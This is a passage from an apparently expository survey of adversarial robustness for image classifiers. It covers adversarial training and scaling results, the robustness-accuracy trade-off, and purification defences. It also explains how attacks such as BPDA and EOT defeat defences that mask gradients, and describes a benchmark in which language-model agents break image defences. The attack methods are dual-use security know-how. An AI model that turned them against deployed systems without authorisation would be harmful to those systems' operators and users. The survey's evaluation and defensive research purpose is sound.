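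Mehouachi and Jabari also ran lp-FGSM under this protocol. On its own it reached 46.77%, a point below N-FGSM, although it had scored higher than N-FGSM in their own comparison. With a noisy start and a consistency penalty it reached 49.62% and took 1.42 times as much computation as FGSM training. As a control, they gave plain FGSM the same two additions, and one of its three runs still collapsed at epoch 37, when accuracy on the held-out images under 10-step PGD fell from 47% to 16%. The adaptive step does not always prevent collapse either, since on CIFAR-100 lp-FGSM without the additions collapsed late in training at the setting that had worked on CIFAR-10.

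## What adversarial training achieves and what it costs

On RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 track, which allows changes of up to 8/255, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 has a robust accuracy of about 44%. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) notes that the best entry by 2023, from Peng and colleagues, had reached 71%. A larger training run raised the record to 73.71% (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). MeanSparse, also from 2024, holds the current record of 75.28%. It modifies an adversarially trained network by suppressing small variations of its internal features around their means. It still led when Bunzel surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026, and the newest RobustBench model in that survey dated from 2024.

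That is a gain of about 31 points in seven years. It still leaves a quarter of the test images misclassified, on a data set where ordinary networks are more than 99% accurate.

### What produced the gains

Part of the improvement came from stopping training at the right time. If adversarial training goes on long enough, accuracy on attacked test images gets worse even as the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this effect, called robust overfitting, in 2020. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that does best on attacked held-out images, as Pan and Yao did in their benchmark. Weight averaging also helps.

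More data brought a further gain. Researchers first added unlabelled photographs, which they labelled with an ordinary classifier. Later they found that artificial images also worked. The best of these now come from diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image through many small denoising steps. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 can produce hundreds of millions of new variations, so the classifier need not train on the same images repeatedly. The benefit is still a little surprising, because the generator learned only from photographs that the classifier could have used directly.

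Debenedetti and colleagues tried to separate these influences by training 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the loss (standard PGD training or TRADES), the size of the network, its activation function, the number of attack steps and the use of weight averaging, with or without a million generated images. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted AutoAttack accuracy from these choices. Generated data, the loss and network size contributed most to its predictions. The loss and weight averaging made a large difference when no generated images were used, but adding those images made the training details matter less and network size matter more. Weight averaging always came with four times as many training epochs, so the results don't separate the effects of the two.

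Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning for some data distributions. But Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that in the worst case over all distributions it needs no more than ordinary learning, apart from a constant factor. Their result holds for any set of allowed perturbations and any family of two-class classifiers with VC dimension $d$, a measure of the family's flexibility. If some member of the family is perfectly robust, a number of examples proportional to $d/r$ (plus a term for the desired confidence) is enough to reach a robust error rate of $r$.

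The method trains a classifier on every possible subset of the data and takes a majority vote. The proof leaves out one example at a time and counts how often the vote fails on the omitted example. A classifier whose training subset includes an example classifies all of that example's perturbations correctly. A given pattern of $k$ mistakes can therefore come only from subsets that omit all $k$ examples, and these make up at most a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all subsets. A family with VC dimension $d$ can produce only a limited number of patterns, so the vote fails at most $60d$ times, however large the data set.

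The theorem assumes that each training run finds the exact minimum of the worst-case loss, which PGD training of a deep network does not do. It is also a worst-case result, so robust learning on photographs may still need more data. But it shows that robustness does not always require more data. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest looking for variants of adversarial training that generalise better from the available data.

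### How far computing power can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much robustness larger networks, more data and better data could still add. They carried out 238 training runs on CIFAR-10, using networks with 6 to 316 million weights and 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality, as measured by FID. This score compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. It ranged from 35.54 for the worst setting to 1.65 for the best.

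They described the test loss with a formula of the kind that researchers use for language models:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E .$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data set grows, but $E$ does not change with either. The values of $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality, so the formula can also predict how well training on perfect generated images would work.

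According to the fitted formula, an earlier record-holding network by Wang and colleagues was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount of computation, a network of 79 million weights reached 71.59% robust accuracy, while the earlier network, with 267 million weights, reached 70.69%. The record run used a larger network and 500 million images, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Another run reached 71.7% robust accuracy without using any real photographs directly.

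The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about the same level and estimate that a network would need $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations of training to match it. That would take 25,000 of the leading 2024 graphics processors about 3,000 years. Their record run took a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion, and the number of years shouldn't be taken literally. It also assumes that training methods and architectures stay as they are. The conclusion that scaling alone won't be enough still seems fairly safe.

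Debenedetti and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simpler formula, in which the best robust accuracy grows as computation to the power 0.01. Ten times the computation would multiply accuracy by only about 1.023, raising it from 60% to 61.4%, for example. The carbon emissions of training grew almost in proportion to computation.

### Errors that people share

A ceiling near 90% could be an artefact of the formula, or it could mean that some of the attacked images are impossible to classify correctly. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the originals.

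The human judges recognised about 64% of the altered images on average. If they would also have recognised the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team classed 727 of the altered images as invalid because too few of the four judges could identify the labelled class. For 39% of these, most of the judges chose the same wrong class as the network.

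These 727 images are not adversarial examples by the usual definition, because their true class has changed. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%, leaving a gap of about 17 points. The study is small, and its judges were members of the research team looking at 32×32 images. Its human score probably overstates human robustness, because the attack targeted the network rather than people. Still, the study gives good reason to think that 100% is the wrong target at 8/255.

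### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust models normally report the model's clean accuracy but not what the same architecture achieves with ordinary training. Bunzel built VanillaBench to add this comparison for 186 RobustBench models in four tracks. It compares each model's clean accuracy with several references, including the best ordinarily trained model and one with the same or a similar architecture. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points, and its last column excludes architectures for which only a similar match was available.

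| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap, same or similar architecture | Gap, same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 | −8.52 |

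About half of the comparisons use an ordinarily trained model with a similar architecture, because nobody had published a result for one with the same architecture. This matters most on CIFAR-100, where only ten models have an exact match. The averages may also understate how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, since about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models in the ℓ∞ tracks used additional data.

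The most robust models also lose accuracy on unaltered images. MeanSparse has 93.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best ordinary model has 99.5%, so MeanSparse makes about thirteen times as many errors. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean and 44.78% robust accuracy, and the most robust ImageNet model has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy.

Under a milder threat model, the best models lose almost no clean accuracy. On the ℓ2 track, another MeanSparse network has 95.51% clean and 87.28% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 0.17 points higher than that of its ordinary counterpart, which has a similar but not identical architecture. Of the 184 models with a matched reference, only two exceed their reference by a larger margin, both by less than half a point.

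### Is the loss unavoidable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that the trade-off can be inherent in the data. They constructed a simple distribution to prove it. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

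With $p=0.95$, $d=900$ and $\eta=0.1$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 1/30, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for high clean accuracy will therefore use the weak features.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can shift every weak feature by $-0.2y$. This changes their mean from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, so the sign of their average is wrong 99.87% of the time. The same budget cannot flip the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

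No classifier can combine near-perfect clean accuracy with high robust accuracy on this data. After the attack, a typical input of class +1 has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1, so it looks exactly like an unaltered input of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that gets the unaltered input right must get the attacked one wrong. Because the strong feature is right 95% of the time, such attacked inputs are 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as common as the unaltered inputs they resemble. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19 times the clean error rate. At 99% clean accuracy, it cannot exceed 19%, regardless of the model or the amount of training data.

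The proof is correct, but researchers dispute how far it applies to photographs. It assumes an attack that can make one class indistinguishable from another within the budget. The 727 invalid images suggest that this happens on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Yet people recognised most of the images that defeated the best network, so the attack leaves much of the information about the true class intact. Pang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the trade-off may instead come from the usual definition of robustness, which demands too much smoothness by requiring a constant answer throughout the budget, even where the true class probabilities change. Others dispute the premise that natural classes lie too close together for a classifier to be both smooth and accurate.

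The average clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard rose from 87.14% for those published in 2018 to 91.42% for those published in 2024, so at least part of the earlier loss of accuracy was avoidable. Nobody has shown how much of the remaining loss is inherent.

### Outside the trained budget

Adversarial training prepares a network for one kind of change, but a real attacker may use another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 defended models with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error on each image, so a single test gives robust accuracy at every budget. They used four norms, including ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0, the number of changes. The table shows robust accuracy for five of their CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 test images. The two ResNet-18 networks come from the same research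 group.

| Changes used in training | ℓ1 budget 12 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (Wang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| ℓ∞ (ResNet-18) | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| ℓ2 (ResNet-18) | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

Training on ℓ∞ changes carries over well to the small ℓ2 budget but badly to ℓ1, probably because an ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker move a dozen colour values from one end of their range to the other, whereas ℓ∞ training never moves any value by more than 8/255. Training on all three norms gives more even robustness, but the resulting model is much less robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 than models trained only on ℓ∞.

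The ranking of models also depends on the size of the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places as the ℓ∞ budget changed. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. On that measure, a network by Gowal and colleagues comes first for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, although two others are slightly more accurate at 8/255. The curve itself is more useful to someone who knows which budgets matter, since the area gives weight to budgets that may be irrelevant.

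An attacker who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount, does the most damage. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports tests of this kind of attack on five CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ changes. With 20 of the 1,024 pixels altered, their robust accuracy was between 3.1% and 8.5%, while a network trained specifically against changes to a few pixels kept 58.0%. The ℓ∞ training still helped, since an ordinary network fell to 0.1% with only ten altered pixels. This benefit is uncertain on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 17.2% with 20 altered pixels and two of the four ℓ∞-trained networks kept less (10.5% and 16.9%).

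### Do robust networks categorise as people do?

If a network stopped relying on patterns that people cannot see, its categories might become more like human ones. Earlier work gave this idea some support. When researchers generated images that a robust network and an ordinary one classified differently, people tended to agree with the robust network.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) paired robust networks from a set of four strong ImageNet classifiers. They assigned each network in a pair a different class, such as "lion" and "race car". An evolutionary search then adjusted the input of an image generator until each network classified the generated image as its assigned class with high confidence. Sixty participants chose between the two classes for the resulting 1,008 images, with ten people judging each image.

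Each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images that targeted it, no better than chance. The average had to be 50%, because the two networks in a pair always give opposite answers. The experiment could still have shown that people consistently sided with one network, but it did not. The participants were not guessing at random, since a person's answer matched the majority choice of the others at least 85% of the time.

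A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The networks that were more robust did not agree with people more often. These figures do not carry over to ordinary photographs, because the images were strange and chosen to make robust networks disagree. But they are consistent with how adversarial training works, since it trains a network to give stable answers close to natural images and does not directly teach it where categories should end further away.

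### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, think that this distant region explains why adversarial examples persist. The images that clearly show a cat to a person are a tiny part of all possible images. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the set of inputs a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence, by contrast, extends in almost every direction, so any image lies close to that set and a small change can move it inside.

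To measure this, they started from images of random noise and adjusted each one until the network was confident that it belonged to the chosen class. They then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images spanned by applying the participation ratio, which Mehouachi and Jabari used on gradients, to the variances of the images along their principal directions. The estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. They call the mismatch exponential because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension.

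Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, though even the most robust had sets of about 250 dimensions. Nearly all the images sampled from these sets looked like noise to a person, but a few from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

A simple model shows why dimension should affect distance. Suppose the set is an ellipsoid of dimension $d$ and typical radius $R$ in a space of $D$ input values. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

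$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^2 .$$

Every direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6 to the squared distance, which is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In an example with $D=3072$, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional set to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. That is still a distance of about 7, while no perturbation within 8/255 has an ℓ2 length above 1.74. The model therefore explains the direction of the effect, but not why adversarial changes are so small.

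The measurements have a weakness too. Random noise has a participation ratio near 3,072, so a network that needs only a small change to become confident will get a high score almost automatically. The measured dimension therefore partly measures the distance to the set. Robust networks are also less confident, typically 60% to 70% on test images they classify correctly, which makes the 90% threshold much stricter for them. The correlation with robustness is real but does not show that high dimension causes adversarial examples. A stronger test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional sets and see whether they become robust.

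## Removing perturbations with image processing and learned reconstruction

Adversarial training produces a new network, usually with several times the normal compute and some loss of accuracy on clean images. Perturbation removal can leave the classifier unchanged. The defender applies a function $g$ to the input and classifies $g(x)$ instead of $x$. A good $g$ removes the attacker's perturbation and keeps the features that identify the object, so it should hardly change an ordinary image.

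Researchers proposed many defences of this kind between 2016 and 2018, often with impressive results. Most of those results did not hold once attackers took $g$ into account.

### Five fixed transformations

Guo and colleagues compared five standard image-processing transformations. For cropping and rescaling, they took 30 random crops of 90×90 pixels from each 224×224 image, enlarged them to full size and averaged the classifier's predictions. This moves and rescales the perturbation, so it no longer lines up with the features the attacker targeted.

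Reducing the colour depth rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, in this case eight (3 bits). JPEG compression instead rounds the strengths of coarse and fine patterns within small blocks of the image, and it discards the most information from the finest patterns.

Rounding colour values can leave the average perturbation unchanged. Eight levels are about 36 steps apart on the 255-step scale. If the values are spread evenly and an attacker raises each by 8 steps, about 78% round to the same level as before, but the other 22% move up a whole level, so the average change is still 8 steps. For the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs described earlier, the attack moves the score by about 1.93 with or without rounding.

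Total variation minimisation redraws the image from a random sample of its pixels. The defender keeps about half of the values and looks for a smooth image $z$ that agrees with them:

$$\min_z\ \|M\odot(z-x)\|_2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z).$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for the kept values and 0 for the others. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the weight given to smoothness. Small isolated changes increase the total variation, so the minimisation tends to remove them, along with some real texture.

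Image quilting rebuilds an image from pieces of other images. Guo and colleagues stored a million 5×5 patches from unaltered ImageNet photographs. For each patch of the incoming image, the defence finds the most similar stored patches, picks one and joins it to the adjacent patches along a seam chosen to hide the edges. The rebuilt image contains no pixels that the attacker changed, although the attacker can still influence which patches the defence picks.

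### The ImageNet experiment

Guo and colleagues tested the transformations on a ResNet-50 that classified 76% of clean ImageNet images correctly. They used four attacks: FGSM, I-FGSM (ten steps of the basic iterative method), DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner (CW). DeepFool repeatedly treats the nearest decision boundary as flat and moves the image towards it. CW minimises the ℓ2 length of the change plus a penalty that applies until the classifier makes a mistake. In this gray-box test, the attacker knew the network's weights but not the defence.

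Without a defence, the attacks nearly always succeeded. The network classified 40% to 60% of the attacked images correctly with cropping, and 30% to 40% with total variation minimisation or quilting. Quilting worked almost as well against strong attacks as against weak ones, but it severely reduced accuracy on clean images.

Retraining the network on transformed images improved the results a great deal, but it loses the advantage of not having to change the classifier. Quilting then withstood 80% to 90% of the attacks made on the original network. The best system combined cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting with a different architecture, Inception-v4. Its accuracy was about 71% under attack and 75.1% on clean images.

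In a harder test, the attacker had the weights of the retrained network but still did not know about the transformation. The table gives accuracy when the ℓ2 length of the change was 6% of the image's length. The last row shows ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on FGSM examples, some of them generated using other networks.

| Defence | No attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | DeepFool | CW |
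|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.41% | 49.52% | 43.89% | 44.92% | 41.06% |
| Total variation | 66.29% | 31.37% | 40.99% | 44.69% | 48.41% |
| Quilting | 69.66% | 39.55% | 33.22% | 34.54% | 30.51% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3% | 69.15% | 5.07% | 1.84% | 22.23% |

The comparison gives the transformations an unfair advantage. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, the attacker lacked access to part of their system, while attacks on the adversarially trained network had full access. That network had also been trained only on one-step adversarial examples, which often gives little protection against iterative attacks.

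Guo and colleagues concluded that a strong transformation should be random and non-differentiable, so that an attacker cannot compute useful gradients through it. They even considered it a weakness of adversarially trained networks that an attacker can differentiate them. But these properties only make adversarial examples harder to compute, without reducing how many exist.

### MagNet and its autoencoders

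Unlike a fixed transformation, a trained one can learn what natural images look like. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, usually through a simpler internal representation. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary images should reproduce those well and other inputs badly. *MagNet* (Meng, 2017) used autoencoders both to detect adversarial examples and to repair them.

The first kind of detector rejects an input when the autoencoder's reconstruction differs too much from it. A second kind compares the classifier's predictions for the input and its reconstruction, which should barely differ for an ordinary image. Inputs that pass go through another autoencoder, the "reformer", and the classifier receives the reconstruction. The assumption is that natural images lie near a manifold, a thin surface within the space of all images, and that adversarial examples lie off it.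 The detectors reject adversarial examples that are far from the manifold, and the reformer moves closer ones back towards it.

On MNIST, MagNet was more than 99% accurate against nine of ten attacks by someone who knew the classifier but not the defence. When the attacker also had access to the reformer, every adversarial example succeeded. Meng did not find this surprising, because a classifier with a filter in front of it is another classifier, and as long as it is imperfect, it will have adversarial examples.

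Meng's answer was to train many different autoencoders and pick one at random for each session or input. If the attacker knew the design but not the weights, this raised accuracy from 0% to 80%. (Meng calls this setting gray-box too, but the attacker knows more than in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, where the defence itself was a secret.)

Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke this version the same year, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for changes that passed all the detectors and fooled the classifier whichever autoencoder processed the image. The resulting images also worked against the defender's separately trained autoencoders, with a success rate of 99% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The defence still forced the attacker to make somewhat larger changes, with an average ℓ2 length of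 0.45 on CIFAR-10 instead of 0.30.

An attacker can get past MagNet without knowing it is in use. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) attacked the undefended classifier with a method that keeps the ℓ1 norm of the change small. The resulting adversarial images easily got past MagNet on both data sets.

Carlini and Wagner also tested APE-GAN, which trains a network to turn adversarial images back into clean ones. Their attack always succeeded, and it found perturbations that the network made larger. The attacked images were at an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before passing through APE-GAN and 5.8 afterwards.

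### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Two defences from 2018 replaced the autoencoder with a generative model. They are early forms of purification, which later work performs with diffusion models. PixelDefend uses PixelCNN, a model that estimates how probable each pixel value is, given the pixels before it. PixelDefend replaces each pixel value in turn with the most probable one within a small distance of the original. The result approximates the most natural-looking image near the input.

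Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, whose generator $G$ turns a vector $z$ of random numbers into an image resembling the training data. For each input, the defence searches for the nearest image that the generator can produce:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|,$$

and the classifier receives $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. The search uses gradient descent from several random starting points. If the generator can produce only natural-looking digits, a meaningless pattern of tiny changes should not survive the search.

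This argument needs every image near the generator's output to be one that the classifier gets right, which turns out to be false.

### The guided denoiser

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) starts with an ordinary denoising network, trained to make attacked images match the clean originals pixel by pixel. It removed most of the noise but did little to improve the classifier's accuracy. At the larger of the paper's two perturbation budgets, attacks on an ImageNet-trained Inception-v3 classifier left an average pixel error of 0.0437. The denoiser reduced this to 0.0164, yet accuracy on the attacked images fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. A cruder denoiser left more than twice the error, 0.0360, but raised accuracy on attacked images to 36.7%, while reducing accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 58.3%.

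Liao and colleagues attribute this to error amplification. The small error that remains grows from layer to layer of the classifier until it changes the answer. Their remedy was to measure the denoiser's error inside the classifier instead of at the pixels:

$$L=\|f_l(\hat x)-f_l(x)\|_1 .$$

Here $\hat x$ is the denoised image, $x$ is the clean original and $f_l$ is the output of the classifier's layer $l$. One version uses the last convolutional layer for $l$, and another uses the final class scores. In both, the classifier's own weights stay fixed, and training needs no class labels because the clean image supplies the target. A third version also keeps the weights fixed but uses the usual classification loss, which needs labels.

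Liao and colleagues trained the denoisers on 210,000 attacked images made from 30,000 photographs. The guided denoiser won the defence track of the 2017 competition that Kurakin and colleagues describe, by a large margin. It could also protect classifiers other than the one that guided its training. However, the attacks in Liao and colleagues' own tests targeted the bare classifier and did not take the denoiser into account. They acknowledge in a footnote that their "white-box" attacks should therefore be called oblivious.

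### Gradient masking and its causes

A defence may look strong because the attacker did not know about it, as in several of the experiments above. Gradient masking can also make a defence look strong when the attacker knows everything.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a certificate. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking in which the defence's design makes the gradients useless. They distinguish three causes.

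Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. In the simplest example, the defence rounds colour values. A very small change to a colour value almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. For example, a gradient computed for one random crop may be wrong for the next crop the classifier receives. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as Defense-GAN's search or PixelDefend's pass through every pixel. Differentiating through so many steps multiplies many factors together, and the product becomes extremely small or extremely large.

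Several symptoms can reveal the problem without a new attack. An iterative attack may do no better than a one-step attack, or an attacker who can see the model may do no better than one who cannot. A larger perturbation budget may not raise the success rate, and some attacks may fail even with an unlimited budget. Random sampling may also find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses.

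Some published results already had these symptoms. The paper on Defense-GAN reported that a white-box attack with no limit on the size of the change fooled the strongest model less than 5% of the time. This suggests that the attack got stuck, since an attacker with no limit could replace the image with a different digit.

### BPDA and EOT

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence to compute the classifier's output but substitutes a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. A cleaning function is supposed to leave ordinary images nearly unchanged, so $g(x)\approx x$, and the simplest stand-in is a function that does nothing:

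$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(x)} .$$

The attacker repeatedly cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and uses it to update the uncleaned image. The gradient is slightly wrong each time, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors largely average out.

Rounding to 8 levels hides the attack direction from a gradient-based attack without making the linear classifier any safer. The true gradient through the rounding is zero, so the attack fails. BPDA ignores the rounding when computing the gradient and recovers the classifier's weights. The attacker can then move every value by 8/255 in the right direction, which changes the score by about 1.93.

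The real defence has to stay in the forward computation. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in there as well, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times weaker against thermometer encoding. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its stand-in replaces each abrupt switch from zero to one with a gradual ramp.

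For random defences they use Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, a method from 2017. The attacker looks for a change that works on average over the defence's random choices $t$:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb E_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

At each step the attacker draws $k$ random transformations, computes a gradient through each and averages the gradients. Against one of the seven defences, which randomly switches off parts of the network, $k=10$ was enough. Total variation minimisation and quilting are random and non-differentiable, so the attack on them combines EOT with BPDA.

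When a defence runs a very long computation, the attacker can also search in a different space. Against Defense-GAN, the attacker adjusts $z$ instead of the pixels, so every candidate $G(z)$ is an image the generator can produce. The attacker then differentiates through the generator only once, rather than through Defense-GAN's whole search.

### What was left of the defences

Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of the seven defences completely and one partly, under each paper's own threat model. The table shows those that change the input before classification. A budget of 0.031 is about 8/255.

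| Defence | Test | Accuracy reported earlier | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Best transformation of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet, smallest ℓ2 budget they considered | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0.0% |
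| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 | over 95% for the strongest model | 55% |

The paper that proposed random resizing and padding considered an attack over many random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". EOT made such an attack work, even when success required fooling the classifier ten times out of ten. Athalye and colleagues note that quilting may be harder to defeat if the attacker does not know the exact process, but this is a weaker claim than the one originally made for quilting.

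Attacks have only partly broken Defense-GAN. Athalye and colleagues searched over $z$ and found images that the generator could produce exactly, that looked like the original digit, and that the classifier got wrong. The average change needed was only 1.46 times as large as for an undefended classifier. If Defense-GAN's own search were perfect, it would return such an image unchanged and the attack would succeed. The search is imperfect and often returns a different image, which makes the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time. Part of Defense-GAN's remaining robustness therefore comes from errors in its search, and a better attack might remove that part too.

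The two defences that did not obscure their gradients both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for either of them, and the network by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding PixelDefend to adversarial training did not improve robustness. Adding thermometer encoding reduced robustness, apparently because the network had trained against a weak attack designed for the encoding.

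The guided denoiser was not among the nine, but Athalye and Carlini broke it in the same year. They attacked the denoiser and the classifier as a single network and reduced accuracy to 0%. They needed no new technique, since the denoiser is differentiable.

### Adaptive attacks

These failures changed how researchers expect defences to be tested. In an adaptive attack, the defender first specifies the defence in full, and the attacker may then use every detail of it. If the defender changes the defence afterwards, the new version must be tested with a new attack. Athalye and colleagues compare this with keeping a test set separate from the training data. They also reject limits on the attacker's computing time, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is not meaningfully more robust than one that takes one second.

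The standard is harder to meet than it sounds. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although the developers of those defences had tried to evaluate them adaptively. Defenders have an incentive to stop looking when an attack fails, but the attack may have failed only because the loss function or the stand-in was badly chosen.

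### Automating the attacks

Breaking a defence takes skill and the result is easy to check, so it makes a good test for language-model agents. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of image defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples. Their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences written as teaching exercises, but only 37% of the defences in original research code. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%, respectively. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the research defences.

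In an earlier version of the paper by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), the benchmark contains 24 exercises and 51 research implementations, found by searching more than 600,000 papers. Most of the candidate defences would not run even after a few hours of work. A defence counts as broken when its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy, with perturbations limited to 8/255 in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

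The agents worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that version, turned 31 of the 51 research defences into functions that take an image and return class probabilities, made 22 of these differentiable, ran a working FGSM attack on 13 and ran a working multi-step attack on 11. When FGSM worked but the multi-step attack did not, the obstacle was gradient masking, which the agent never correctly fixed. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early release of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that early release.

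Carlini and colleagues warn that breaking a defence in the benchmark does not prove that the original is broken, because some of the benchmark's implementations are simplified. Nobody seems to have published scores for newer models. The 2025 figures probably understate what current agents can do, because agents have become much better at long software tasks. If such attacks become cheap and reliable, defenders could run them before publishing.

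### Compression before the attack

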